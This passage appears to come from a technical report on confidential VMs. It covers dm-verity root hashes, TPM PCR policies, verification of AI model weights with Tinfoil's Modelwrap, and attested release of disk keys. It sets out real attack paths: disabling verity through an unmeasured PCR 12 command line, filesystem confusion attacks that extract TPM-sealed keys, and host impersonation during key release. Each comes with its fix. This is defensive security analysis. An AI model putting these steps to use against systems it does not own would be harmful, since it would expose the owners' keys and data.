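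The consequences appear in an advisory of 5 December 2025, numbered GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7, which a public vulnerability database carries as OSV's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025). An account operator who has altered the root filesystem could get the key as follows:

1. The operator edits UefiData, the firmware settings that AWS stores for the machine, and adds a boot entry with an extra command line that turns off root filesystem checking.
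2. The firmware starts the genuine UKI and records its hash in PCR 4, which therefore has the expected value.
3. Because Secure Boot is off, the boot software accepts the extra command line. It records it in PCR 12.
4. The kernel starts without integrity checking and runs the altered filesystem.
5. The altered software requests an attestation document and sends it to KMS. The policy checks only PCR 4, so KMS releases the key.

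On an image that uses systemd's generator, `systemd.verity=no` could serve as the extra parameter. The TPM recorded the change correctly, but the policy didn't cover the register that held it, so the attack works without breaking dm-verity or forging a measurement. The advisory rates the flaw medium, at 6.0 out of 10. The attacker needs high privileges, but the potential damage to confidentiality and integrity is also high.

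AWS fixed the tool in version 1.1.0, released on 1 December, by adding PCR 12 to its output with a value of zero. The register starts at zero and any measurement changes it, so a zero means that the stub received no extra command line. The new version doesn't change existing policies, so customers have to add the PCR 12 condition to those themselves. The advisory gives the exact line for people who can't upgrade.

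The alternative is to turn on Secure Boot and check PCR 7, which records the Secure Boot policy. Under Secure Boot, the stub ignores an outside command line only if the UKI has one built in, so owners who rely on this need to check that theirs does.

### Checking every parameter the kernel receives

The verifier must check the whole effective command line, meaning every parameter that reaches the kernel from any source. Checking only for the expected `roothash=` value isn't enough, since another parameter may turn off the integrity check.

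With measured direct boot, one comparison covers this because QEMU hashes the final command line. A UKI needs more care because boot entries are only one way to change its behavior. A UKI can contain several profiles, each with its own command line, and the first boot argument selects one. systemd's examples include one profile that resets the machine and another that offers the machine's disks to other computers. PCR 4 covers all the profiles, so its value is the same whichever one runs. The stub records the selected profile in PCR 12 unless it is profile zero.

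The hypervisor can also pass extra parameters through SMBIOS, the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its software. The stub ignores those parameters when it detects a confidential VM. On other machines it uses them and records them in PCR 12.

A zero in PCR 12 thus rules out extra parameters, add-ons and alternative profiles, as well as credentials and configuration files left next to the UKI. It doesn't rule out system extensions, which are images that add programs to the initramfs, because the stub records those in PCR 13. systemd relies on the initramfs to accept only signed extensions. If the VM should have no extensions, the verifier can also require PCR 13 to be zero.

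PCR 12 is easy to miss. In his 2024 guide, Kulke read PCRs 0 to 11 and suggested PCR 11 as a reference value, with PCRs 4 and 7 as further candidates. A verifier who used PCRs 4 and 11 without Secure Boot would have had the same gap as AWS's customers.

### One exact hash or any signed one

A policy that pins the root hash accepts only one disk image. Each security update produces a new measurement, and every verifier needs the new value before it can accept the updated guest. Arko and Asad handle this with an allow-list that records each release's measurement, version, platform and required firmware level. A verifier can then accept, for example, version 5 or later, and retire a release by deleting its entry.

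Signatures avoid these constant changes. On AWS, the owner signs each UKI and installs the matching certificate as the only one the machine accepts. PCR 7 then stays the same between releases, so a single KMS policy continues to work. With dm-verity, the owner can also supply a signature for the root hash, which the kernel checks against its trusted keys. The measured boot files can then require a valid signature on the root hash instead of specifying the hash itself.

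Old signatures remain valid under both methods, so anyone who controls the disk can put back an image from before a security fix and still pass a PCR 7 policy. AWS's documentation acknowledges this weakness. To block old images, the owner must create a new certificate, put it in the policy and update the images. This is at least as much work as replacing a pinned value, and an owner who forgets to do it gets no warning.

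A UKI or add-on can carry SBAT data, which lets a policy update revoke old versions without listing each file or changing the certificate. The updated policy has to reach the guest, though, and a host that stores the guest's firmware settings could restore an older one unless the verifier checks which policy was in force.

For SEV-SNP, *sev-snp-measure* can also create an ID block containing the expected launch measurement, which the owner signs. Under AMD's firmware specification, the secure processor does not complete the launch if the actual measurement differs from the one in the block. The attestation report then includes the exact measurement, a hash of the signing key, and the owner's version number for the image. A verifier can accept any image that is signed with that key and has a high enough version number, without needing a new value for each release. This excludes older images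 with known security flaws only if the owner raises the number whenever a release fixes one.

Without such a version check, pinning is safer for a guest that receives secrets. An owner who forgets to update a pinned policy will notice because the new image is locked out, but one who forgets to change a certificate probably won't notice that an old image is still accepted.

### Knowing what a root hash stands for

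A verifier who finds the expected root hash knows that the disk is the intended one, but not which software is on it. To find out, the verifier can rebuild the disk image from source and compare the hashes, or trust whoever published the hash.

Rebuilding works only if the build is reproducible. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) defines this as getting a bit-for-bit identical result from the same source code, build environment and instructions. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because they record the current time, the path of the build directory or a random value, or because they process files in whatever order the filesystem lists them. Disk images can also differ in the filesystem's random identifier and the dm-verity salt. A single different timestamp in a 10 GB image completely changes the root hash.

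Developers can remove most of these differences. Build tools that support the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` setting use a fixed date instead of the current one, and the program diffoscope shows where two results differ. Yang and colleagues build a Rocky Linux image with mkosi and report that identical inputs produce identical UKIs, bit for bit. Because the root hash is inside the UKI, two identical UKIs also mean identical root filesystems. (They say this makes TDX's MRTD predictable, but by their own description the MRTD covers the firmware, and the UKI affects RTMR[1].)

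*Reproducibility is Not Enough* distinguishes reproducible software from verifiable software, for which an outsider can work out the source version and build environment from the published file and its accompanying data. Neither can be determined from the root hash alone, so a publisher who wants others to check it also needs to release build instructions that name the exact source version, packages and tools for each release.

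If a build isn't reproducible, outsiders have to trust someone else for the expected measurement. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) reports that the standard build process for Nitro Enclaves, AWS's small isolated virtual machines, is generally not reproducible, and that AWS instead uses a "measurement notary" to supply expected values. The paper considers two enclaves that need to verify each other. Their images can't each contain the other's measurement, because each measurement would then depend on the other. The paper proposes that each enclave rebuild the other's image from source and compute the expected measurement itself, which requires a reproducible build.

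Arko and Asad propose another way, which they call an attested build. Their company's tool, Kettle, runs the build in a confidential VM and writes a document listing the source version, the dependencies, the tools and the hashes of the finished files. It puts a hash of this document in the attestation report, which the processor signs. Someone who later receives a disk image can check the signature, the measurement of the build VM and the hash of the image without repeating the build, so the build doesn't have to be reproducible.

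This shifts trust from the publisher to the processor's maker and the software on the build machine. The verifier still needs to know what software the build machine's own measurement represents. Kettle's developers make the build machine's image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and compare the result with the published value. One reproducible image can support many builds that aren't reproducible themselves, although the document still can't show whether the source code contains a backdoor.

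## Covering serving software and model weights

An AI service in a confidential VM reads software and model weights from disk. The software consists of the operating system and the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests with it. The software and weights could share one disk with one root hash, but giving the weights their own disk is usually more practical.

### Why the weights get their own disk

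The operating system changes with every security patch, while the weights change only when the owner releases a new model. If both were on one disk, a patch to a small library would require rebuilding and redistributing hundreds of gigabytes, and an operator with ten models would have to do it ten times. Tinfoil therefore maintains a single image for the infrastructure and attaches whichever model a guest should serve.

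Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends the same division for a different reason. The program inside the protected guest should be a loader that works with many models and rarely changes. It also can't contain the model owner's secrets, because the image is normally unencrypted and others could reverse-engineer it.

dm-verity needs no changes to support this. Each disk has its own hash tree and root hash, and the kernel sets up a separate dm-verity device for each. The launch measurement has to cover both root hashes, directly or through another hash. A new model changes one of them and an operating system patch changes the other. Verifiers need a new expected measurement in either case, but the owner doesn't have to rehash the disk that stayed the same.

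### The inference server and its container

The simplest way to cover the inference server is to install it on the operating system's disk. In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the guest image contains the server, the attestation client, the GPU libraries and the startup logic. The AI service Confer puts the open-source inference server vLLM on a root filesystem whose root hash is on the measured command line. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* describes a similar image for Intel TDX, where the command line, including the root hash, is measured into the runtime register RTMR[2].

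Tinfoil also lets customers supply their own server as a container image, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, the guest's configuration file must identify the image by its SHA-256 digest. A tag such as `latest` wouldn't be enough, because the publisher can later point it at a different image. The digest covers a short manifest that lists a digest for each of the image's layers, so it fixes all the files in the container.

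The guest downloads these layers after boot, and neither disk's root hash covers them. The guest needs to check them only once, at download, if it then keeps them in protected memory. Tinfoil mounts the guest's disks read-only and puts temporary data on a ramdisk, which the host can't alter. If a guest unpacked its containers onto a disk controlled by the host, it would have to check them again at every read.

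The server's settings need protection too. Tinfoil's measured configuration file includes the server's command-line arguments and any environment variables with literal values. An operator can also list a variable by name only, in which case its value comes from the instance's settings, outside the measured file. A verifier can see that such a variable exists but not its value. This would matter if the variable changed how the server handles the weights, though it hardly matters for a logging level.

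### How Modelwrap builds a weight disk

Tinfoil's open-source tool for packaging weights is called Modelwrap. It works as follows:

1. The user names a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and gives a commit hash that identifies one exact version of its files. A branch name could lead to different files a week later.
2. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges the directories in a standard way.
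3. It writes the files into an EROFS image, the read-only format that AWS also uses for its attestable images.
4. It runs veritysetup on the image, which adds the hash tree and produces the root hash.
5. It outputs a reference made up of the root hash, the size of the filesystem in bytes and an identifier. The operator copies this into the guest's configuration file.
6. At boot, the guest opens the disk with dm-verity and mounts it read-only. The kernel checks each block as the inference server reads it.

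An outsider who repeats steps 1 to 4 should get the same root hash. According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the tool makes the build reproducible by running in a container with a fixed digest and using exact versions of the filesystem and hashing tools from a dated Debian archive. It also removes the random values that normally make disk images differ. The salt is the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and version, and the disk's identifier comes from the same text.

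A change in these tools could still alter the layout of the files. Tinfoil therefore gives each combination of layout and tools a number, called a pack schema, and records it in the configuration file. Someone who rebuilds an old disk can then use the same layout and tools that Tinfoil used. The guest ignores the schema number and checks only the hashes.

Tinfoil's *Example configs* includes a reference for Google's Gemma 4 31B that gives the size as 62,578,683,904 bytes, or exactly 15,277,999 blocks of 4,096 bytes. The guest therefore doesn't need the block count in veritysetup's unprotected header. Version 0.2.1 of Modelwrap, published in July 2026, can take the size from the reference, compute the salt from the model's name and open the disk with `--no-superblock`.

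Deriving the salt from the name also ties the name to the root hash. If the configuration file names a different model, the guest computes the wrong salt and every read fails. But the person who packs the disk can combine any name with any files, so the only way to prove that the weights came from the named Hugging Face commit is to rebuild the disk and get the same root hash. Anyone can do this for a public model.

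### From the attestation report to the weights

Tinfoil's blog and its documentation describe the link to the launch measurement differently. In the blog post, Tinfoil supplies the root hash to dm-verity through the kernel command line. In the documentation, Tinfoil puts the root hash in the configuration file, `tinfoil-config.yml`, and the command line contains only the SHA-256 hash of that file. The published configuration examples also have the root hash in the file, so the blog post appears to leave out a step. The full chain is:

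1. The attestation report contains the launch measurement.
2. The launch measurement covers the kernel command line.
3. The command line contains the hash of the configuration file.
4. The configuration file contains the root hash of the weight disk, the digest of the container image and the server's arguments.
5. The root hash fixes every block on the weight disk.

Software in the guest has to enforce the last three links. During boot, it hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the value on the command line. It then sets up dm-verity with the root hash from the file. The launch measurement must also cover this software, so the software has to be in the initramfs or on a disk with its own measured root hash. Mounting a disk read-only isn't enough, because the host can still write to it.

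The extra step keeps the command line short however many models and containers the guest has. It also puts the related settings in one readable file. In the Gemma example, the model path passed to vLLM contains the root hash, so a reader can see that the server is configured to load the model from the verified disk. But the verifier has to obtain the file, check its hash and read it.

When someone uses Tinfoil's public API, their software verifies a router, which runs in its own confidential VM, and the router verifies the guests that run the models. The router's measured code fixes which software repository belongs to each model, but the router accepts the latest release from that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights without changing the router's measurement.

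Such a change would leave evidence, because Tinfoil publishes each release's measurements in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, and the router provides a list of the releases it currently accepts. A user who checks only the router's attestation report would still miss it. Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets a client accept only one named release of the guest it connects to, but API users connect to the router, so the feature would fix only the router's release. To be sure of getting one exact set of weights, the user has to read a release's configuration file and compare that release with the router's list.

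### What the checks cost

Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models and published the results itself. The hash tree added about 0.8% to the size of each disk, as the arithmetic of the tree predicts. Building a disk took up to 13 minutes:

| Model | Size | Build time | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 110 MB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 747 MB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 688 MB/s |

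(The rates are the sizes divided by the times.) An operator does this work once per model version, but the weights must be loaded every time a server starts. Tinfoil found that loading from fast NVMe drives with an empty page cache took about 80% longer with dm-verity, so a five-minute load would take nine minutes. The relative slowdown should be smaller on slower drives, because more of the loading time is spent waiting for data anyway. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so dm-verity doesn't slow it down.

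Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to speed up such reads by roughly 35%, a figure that comes from the kernel developer who wrote the improvement. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 0/4] Optimize dm-verity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing*, explains that the new code hashes two blocks at once by alternating between the instructions for each, which keeps more of the processor busy. This made the hashing itself up to 98% faster on x86-64 and up to 70% faster on 64-bit Arm.

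Reading from a disk involves more than hashing, so the overall gain is smaller. The driver patch, *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity*, reports a throughput increase of "roughly 35%", with the caveat that the number "jumps around a lot". The gain applies only to processors for which Linux has the optimized code. Biggers had given the same figure and caveat in a June 2024 version of the patch that used a different programming interface, so the figure may not be a new measurement of the code that, according to the kernel's commit record, Patocka accepted.

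If the full 35% speedup applied to Tinfoil's servers, a verified load would take about a third longer than an unverified one, instead of 80% longer (1.8 / 1.35 ≈ 1.33). The 35% and 80% figures both come from developers measuring their own work, and neither comes from a combined test. Operators who care about startup time would need to measure it on their own hardware.

### Other ways to check weights

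An operator could put the weights on the operating system's disk and cover everything with one root hash. This would give the same protection as separate disks, and a service that runs one small model might prefer it because there is only one disk to build. However, every patch would require a new image for every model.

Another option is to sign the model files and check the signature after download. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes a signature as connecting the author's identity to the contents, with the recipient deciding which authors to trust. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop a common format for model signatures, reports that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its own catalog.

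A single signature check isn't enough, because the host can alter the files after the check and before the server reads them again to load the model. The page cache doesn't prevent this when the model is larger than the guest's memory, because Linux has to discard some of the verified pages before the server reads them.

A root hash doesn't identify who made the weights, so it works well alongside the author's signature. Modelwrap's comparison with Hugging Face's checksums shows that the download matches what the site holds, but not that the company named on the page made the weights. An operator can check the author's signature before packing the weights, and dm-verity protects them from then on.

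The guest could also copy the weights into its protected memory, hash the copy and use only that copy. This closes the gap, but it needs enough memory for the whole model. The largest guest in Tinfoil's configuration reference has 512 GB, less than the 554 GB of Kimi K2.

Copying and hashing the weights in pieces would solve the memory problem. The measured configuration would contain a hash for each piece, or one hash of the list of those hashes, and the server would send each verified piece to the GPU before reading the next. This could be as secure as dm-verity, but the inference server would have to do the hashing, so the operator would need to maintain a modified version of it and outsiders would need to review the changes. With dm-verity, Tinfoil can run vLLM unmodified.

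dm-verity's method of checking blocks on demand comes from a different situation. Chromium's *Verified Boot* explains that hashing the whole root partition before startup would have added at least five seconds to the boot time of the netbooks of the day. A laptop reads only part of its disk during a session, so on-demand checks also save hashing. An inference server reads nearly all the weights, so it saves little hashing, but it does avoid reading hundreds of gigabytes twice.

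### Secret weights

For a private model, Modelwrap can pack a local directory and use a hash of its contents in place of the Hugging Face commit. Users can still check the root hash to confirm that the model hasn't changed, but they can't rebuild the disk, so they have to trust the owner about what the model is and how it was trained.

The published reference reveals a little information. It includes the exact size of the filesystem, so an outsider who knows the numerical precision can estimate the number of parameters. Someone who already has an identical copy of the files can also pack them under the same name and check whether the root hashes match. This could expose a company that presents a renamed open model as its own, provided it hadn't altered the files.

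Modelwrap also has an encrypted format that hides the weights from the host. Modelwrap builds the disk as usual, then encrypts all of it, including the hash tree, with AES-XTS, a common disk encryption method. On each read, dm-crypt decrypts the data and dm-verity checks the result. If the host alters the ciphertext, it decrypts to nonsense, which fails the check against the root hash.

Tinfoil derives a separate key for each encrypted disk from the owner's master key, the root hash and the disk's identifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that any encryption method can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key, and that model weights are large enough to make this a practical concern if several models share a key. Separate keys address this risk. The root hash covers the unencrypted data, so the owner can re-encrypt the disk under a new master key without changing the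 root hash or the launch measurement.

NVIDIA's reference architecture allows the encrypted weights to be stored in the guest image, stored on separate encrypted storage, or downloaded from a service after boot. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider controls the guest image and the conditions for releasing the key, and neither the company that runs the hardware nor the customer who sends the data can access the unencrypted weights.

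Encryption with attested key release protects the model's owner, but it doesn't necessarily let users verify which model they are getting. The generic loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend has the same measurement whichever weights it loads. In NVIDIA's design, a provider that keeps the weights outside the image could encrypt a different model with the same key without changing the guest's measurement. Putting the weights' root hash in the measured configuration, as Tinfoil does, lets users verify the model, and encryption still protects the owner.

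### What a matching root hash does not prove

A user who has checked the whole chain knows that the guest can read only the expected data from the weight disk. The server's code and settings determine what it does with that data. Tinfoil's blog post warns about silent quantization and a shortened context window (the amount of text that the model can take into account), and neither requires different weight files. A server can load the genuine weights and round them in memory, or cut off long inputs before the model processes them. If the server's arguments control these behaviors, a reader can find those arguments in the measured configuration.

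The server may also load weights from outside the verified disk. An adapter, which is a small set of additional weights, can change a model's behavior considerably while the original weights stay intact. In Tinfoil's Gemma example, the container has no internet access, so it can't download an adapter, but the container image could include one. Tinfoil requires the configuration file to be public but allows the container image to be private. If the image is private, its digest shows that the program hasn't changed, but outsiders can't inspect the program. The image could contain a second model, and the server could run that model without ever opening the verified disk.

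Even reviewed software can change after launch. Tinfoil's configuration has an option, `cvm_admin`, that gives a container control over the entire guest, including the other containers. A reader who finds this option in the file knows that anyone who can log in to that container can replace the running server. NVIDIA lists malicious guest images and vulnerable inference code among the threats its architecture doesn't address. An attacker who exploits a bug in the server could alter the weights in memory without modifying the disk.

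dm-verity's protection ends when the data reaches the guest's memory, and the server then copies the weights to one or more GPUs. Tinfoil has the guest check each NVIDIA GPU's own attestation during boot, and the guest doesn't start if the check fails. This shows that the GPU is running in its confidential mode, but not that the copy of the weights in its memory is correct.

Large models have to be split across several GPUs, and NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption. Tinfoil doesn't let a guest boot with more than one of these GPUs unless the measured configuration explicitly permits unencrypted traffic, so users can at least see that the operator has accepted the risk. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs don't need this exception in the configurations that Tinfoil supports.

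## Releasing the disk key only to an attested guest

A guest with an encrypted root filesystem needs the key at every boot, before it can run any program from the disk. The owner can send the key over the network after checking the guest's attestation report. The guest can also get the key without outside help, either from a virtual TPM that releases it only after the expected boot, or from the processor, which can compute a key from the launch measurement.

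### Sending the key to a waiting guest

SNPGuard, the tool by Wilke and Scopelliti, implements remote release of the disk key for SEV-SNP. The owner encrypts the root filesystem with dm-crypt, Linux's disk encryption layer, but leaves the measured boot files unencrypted. The guest boots as far as the initramfs and waits there.

1. The owner connects and sends a nonce, a random number for this one exchange.
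2. The guest generates a temporary Diffie-Hellman key pair. Diffie-Hellman is a method by which two parties who exchange only public values arrive at the same secret.
3. The guest requests an attestation report and puts the nonce and its public value in the 64 bytes that it may fill in itself.
4. The owner checks the signature on the report, the launch measurement and the nonce.
5. The owner generates a temporary key pair too, computes the shared secret, and encrypts the disk key with it. The encryption method also detects changes to the message.
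6. The owner sends the encrypted disk key and the owner's own public value.
7. The guest computes the same secret, decrypts the disk key and opens the disk. The initramfs then switches to the root filesystem and starts its first program.

In the textbook form of Diffie-Hellman, the guest picks a secret number a and the owner a secret number b:

guest's public value A = gᵃ, owner's public value B = gᵇ (both modulo a large prime)

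shared secret = Bᵃ = Aᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The host carries all the messages and sees A and B, but it can't feasibly compute the shared secret from them.

A new kernel installed on the encrypted disk by a software update never runs, because the host starts the guest from the separate boot files. Wilke and Scopelliti wanted to use kexec, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel from a running one, but its support for SEV-SNP was unfinished in 2024. The owner therefore has to give the host new boot files for each kernel update, which changes the launch measurement.

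### Why the guest's public value belongs in the report

A nonce shows that the report is fresh, but not who can read the reply. If the guest sent its public value next to the report instead of inside it, the host could start the genuine guest, pass on the owner's nonce, collect a valid report, and forward it with a public value of its own. The owner would find nothing wrong and encrypt the disk key for the host.

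Because the signed report contains the public value, the host can't replace that value without invalidating the signature. It can only relay or drop the messages.

Nothing comparable protects messages from the owner to the guest. Wilke and Scopelliti argue that the owner implicitly proves their identity by supplying the correct disk key, but this shows only that the sender knows the key to the attached disk, and the host could have attached its own. The consequences are described below with the filesystem confusion attack.

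### Leaving the decision to a key service

An owner who doesn't want to approve every restart by hand can run a key broker, a server that stores disk keys and releases each one to guests that satisfy a written policy. AWS offers its own version of this service, KMS, which supports conditions on PCR values.

Intel's collection of confidential computing examples includes a key service for TDX, described in CCZoo's *Attested Boot with encrypted Intel TDVM OS Image*. A script copies an existing guest image into a new one with an encrypted root partition and adds an attestation program and the key service's address to the initramfs. The owner stores the disk key in a file on the key service, under a name such as `luksKey`.

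At boot, a script in the initramfs requests the key with that name from the service. The connection uses RA-TLS, a form of the usual web encryption in which the guest's certificate contains attestation evidence. This ties the connection to the attested guest, as the Diffie-Hellman value does in SNPGuard. The service verifies the guest's quote (Intel's term for a signed attestation report), checks that it holds a secret with the requested name, and sends the key. A second script then opens the disk.

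The name adds no protection because the host can read it in the unencrypted initramfs, so the service must base its decision on the quote alone. A valid signature shows that the guest runs on genuine TDX hardware, but a host can start a TDX guest with any software. The service must therefore also compare the quote's measurements with the expected values for the firmware, boot loader, kernel, initramfs and command line. CCZoo's guide lists the kernel and boot loader among the things attestation should identify, but its description of the key service mentions only the quote and the name. Anyone adapting the example should make sure the policy contains the expected values.

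Even a strict policy can miss something if the boot software doesn't record everything. According to the release notes for systemd 261, its UKI stub had recorded some items in the TPM but not in TDX's runtime registers. The missing items included the selected UKI profile and any add-on that supplies a second initramfs. A key service that relied on the stub's entries in those registers therefore couldn't verify which profile had started. Version 261 adds the missing entries, which changes the expected register values, so owners who upgrade must update their key service's policy.

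The owner retires an old release by deleting its measurement from the broker's policy. Anyone who controls the broker can decrypt every disk whose key it holds, so the broker has to run somewhere the host can't reach, such as on the owner's own premises or in another attested guest.

### What a release proves, and to whom

After a successful exchange, the owner knows that the key went to a guest that had started with the expected boot files. The owner can also check whether the guest then opened the right disk. Because the image is encrypted, Wilke and Scopelliti leave the SSH server's private key inside it, along with the list of people who may log in. If the owner later connects and recognizes the server's SSH key, the guest must have decrypted the owner's disk, provided that nobody else ever had the private key. This check doesn't work for a dm-verity guest, because it generates new SSH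 keys at each boot.

An outside verifier learns much less, because the measurement stays the same whatever is on the encrypted disk. An owner could encrypt a system that copies users' data to a third party and start it with the same boot files as one that doesn't.

The key holder can fill this gap by vouching for the disk. For example, a company could put a private TLS key inside the encrypted image and publish the matching certificate with a statement about the software. Users who connect to a server with that certificate would know that the guest had opened the company's disk, but they would still have to trust the company about what the disk contains. To check the software themselves, they need a measured root hash, which can cover the data under the encryption, as in Tinfoil's encrypted weight disks.

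The two techniques compare as follows:

| | dm-verity with a measured root hash | Encrypted disk with remote release |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the guest | Boots without waiting | Waits in the initramfs for the key |
| Secrecy from the host | None | Yes, while the key stays secret |
| Altered blocks | Reads fail | Detected only with added integrity protection |
| What an outside verifier can check | The exact disk image | Only the program that opens the disk |
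| Changing the disk's content | New measurement | Same measurement |
| Writing to the disk | Not possible | Possible |

The boot delay depends mostly on how fast the owner or the key service answers. If the service is down, no guest can restart.

Wilke and Scopelliti expect dm-verity to be faster than dm-crypt combined with dm-integrity, which stores a check value for each sector, but they didn't measure the difference. They also note that dm-verity's read-only root filesystem needs some writable directories, which SNPGuard copies into memory at boot. This takes time and uses RAM. dm-verity will usually be the better choice for a small, public system image, but an image that contains passwords or proprietary code needs encryption regardless of the overhead.

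### Sealing the key to a virtual TPM

With local release, the guest doesn't have to wait for the owner. Its virtual TPM seals the disk key, and at each boot the initramfs uses the TPM to unseal it. *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2025) describes this arrangement for openSUSE. The disk opens without a password if the PCRs hold the expected values; otherwise, a user has to type a recovery password.

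Both methods can coexist on one disk because LUKS2, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks, can store several copies of the volume key, which encrypts the data. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) explains that each copy is held in a keyslot in the disk's header and encrypted under a different password or token. The header is open to tampering, which the next section covers.

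The sealed key is normally stored in that header too, where the host can read it. In a May 2026 article, Red Hat considers this alone to do little harm, because on Microsoft's Azure the sealed key is protected by a 2,048-bit RSA key, which is impractical to break today. An attacker is more likely to recreate the conditions under which the TPM releases the key. Red Hat assumes that the attacker doesn't know the TPM's internal secrets but can boot another operating system on the same virtual machine and send the TPM any command the real guest could.

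That assumption requires a virtual TPM that the host can't read. On SEV-SNP, the TPM can run inside the guest at VMPL0, the highest of four hardware privilege levels. According to Asad and colleagues, neither the hypervisor nor the guest's kernel can then read its memory. A TPM that runs as an ordinary program in the guest offers much less protection. systemd 261 can start one as a fallback and encrypts its stored state with a key derived from a secret in the firmware's settings. If the host stores a confidential VM's firmware settings unencrypted, it could read that secret and decrypt the state. According to systemd's release notes, such a TPM isn't equivalent to a hardware one.

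A policy decides when the TPM unseals the key. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of which Linux components use which registers, distinguishes two forms:

- A literal policy specifies exact values for the chosen PCRs.
- A signed policy accepts any values that a particular key has signed.

With a literal policy, every kernel update leaves the disk locked unless someone updates the policy first. On openSUSE, the tool sdbootutil does this automatically during an update by predicting the PCR values of the next boot and changing the policy to match. With a signed policy, the operating system's publisher signs the expected values for each release. Poettering, systemd's lead developer, describes this as locking the disk to the vendor's public key. Old versions remain valid, as with other signed releases.

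A policy can also be empty, in which case the TPM releases the key to any software that requests it. Through version 257, systemd's tools bound a newly sealed key to the current value of PCR 7 by default. Version 258 dropped this default because Secure Boot settings now change about as often as firmware does, and each change locked people out. The tools now bind a key to no literal PCR value by default, and the developers recommend combining managed policies for PCR 7 with signed policies for PCR 11. An owner who accepts the default and adds no such policy gets a key with an empty policy.

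### Why public images give weak policies

Every guest that runs the same public operating system image with the same Secure Boot settings has the same values in PCRs 4 and 7. Cloud images also let whoever starts them choose the login. Red Hat describes how an attacker could therefore start a fresh copy of the image with the attacker's own login, attached to the victim's virtual TPM. The TPM would then unseal the victim's disk key, even if the key were sealed to both PCRs, because the copy reproduces their values.

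PCR 11 is also the same for every copy of the image at the same stage of boot, but it changes as the boot proceeds. If the policy requires the value that PCR 11 has in the initramfs, an attacker who logs in after that stage is too late to exploit the shared value. The policy doesn't protect against an attacker who can interfere while the initramfs is running.

The registers that matter for a disk policy are these, according to UAPI Group's registry and systemd's own documentation:

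| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| PCR 4 | Boot loader and kernel files started by the firmware |
| PCR 7 | Secure Boot state and certificates |
| PCR 11 | Parts of the UKI, then markers for each boot phase |
| PCR 12 | Outside command lines, credentials, configuration images and add-ons |
| PCR 13 | System extensions for the initramfs |
| PCR 14 | Keys added by the machine's owner (MOK) |
| PCR 15 | Fingerprint of the volume key, machine ID and filesystem identity |

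Red Hat's article recommends adding PCRs 12, 13 and 14 to the policy. It describes an attacker who enrolls a signing key through MOK, a feature for adding keys to a machine's boot software, and uses that key to sign an extension. The extension would run inside the genuine initramfs, where it could request the disk key.

The advice is sound, but the article swaps the labels for PCR 12 and PCR 13. In both systemd's documentation and the registry, PCR 12 covers configuration extensions and PCR 13 covers system extensions. An owner who includes all three registers isn't affected, but one who wants to block only system extensions needs PCR 13. According to the registry's notes, the stub records system extensions in PCR 4, but systemd's list of its own measurements doesn't mention that register, so a policy shouldn't depend on this.

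### A genuine initramfs with a substituted root

A guest can open the wrong encrypted disk even when its PCR values are good at every stage, because the measurements usually stop at the initramfs and don't record which disk the initramfs opened.

The blogger oddlama published an attack based on this gap in January 2025 and called it filesystem confusion. He demonstrated it on real Fedora and NixOS systems. A prepared attacker needs about ten minutes with the machine, according to inks' *Bypassing disk encryption on systems with automatic TPM2 unlock* (2025), a short notice of oddlama's article.

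Planas explains how an attacker can get the disk key by swapping the disk. The initramfs finds its disk by an identifier that isn't secret, so the attacker can put in another encrypted disk with the same identifier. The key from the TPM doesn't open that disk, so the initramfs prompts for a password, and the attacker types the one that does. The boot continues into the attacker's root filesystem. All the boot files were genuine, so the PCRs still hold the expected values, and a program on the attacker's disk can now request the original disk's key from the TPM.

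The host of a confidential VM supplies the guest's disks and the virtual console where the password prompt appears, so it can do all this from software and doesn't need the ten minutes.

Remote release can fail in the same way. In SNPGuard's protocol as Wilke and Scopelliti describe it, the host could pose as the owner, send the guest the key for a disk that the host prepared, and let the guest boot from it. The launch measurement would still match the expected value, because it never changes after launch. Software on the host's disk could then request a new attestation report, contact the real owner and receive the real disk key.

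To prevent this, the owner can put a public key in the measured initramfs and sign the message that delivers the disk key. The initramfs would reject a key from anyone else, and the host can't change the initramfs without changing the measurement. On TDX, the initramfs could also extend a runtime register just before it switches to the root filesystem. A report requested after that point would contain a different register value, so the key service could refuse it.

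### Shutting the door behind the initramfs

To protect disk keys in a TPM, Red Hat requires a UKI, because with separate boot files PCRs 4, 7 and 11 don't cover the initramfs. Without a UKI, an attacker could replace the initramfs with one that gets the key from the TPM and copies it out.

The initramfs must also not allow interactive access. Many Linux systems open an emergency shell when the boot fails, which would give anyone who reaches it full control while the TPM can still release the key. A password prompt carries a similar risk. Pulse Security's *Mashing Enter to bypass full disk encryption with TPM* shows why on a system where the unlocking program Clevis supplies the key automatically. Clevis and the keyboard prompt answer the same request from systemd, so a person at the keyboard can interfere with the automatic unlock. A confidential VM that starts unattended needs neither the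 shell nor the prompt.

Next comes a barrier between the initramfs and the rest of the system. systemd extends PCR 11 with a fixed word at each phase of the boot: `enter-initrd`, `leave-initrd`, `sysinit`, `ready`, and two more at shutdown. When the initramfs finishes, the register changes as follows:

PCR 11 (new) = SHA-256(PCR 11 (old) ‖ SHA-256("leave-initrd"))
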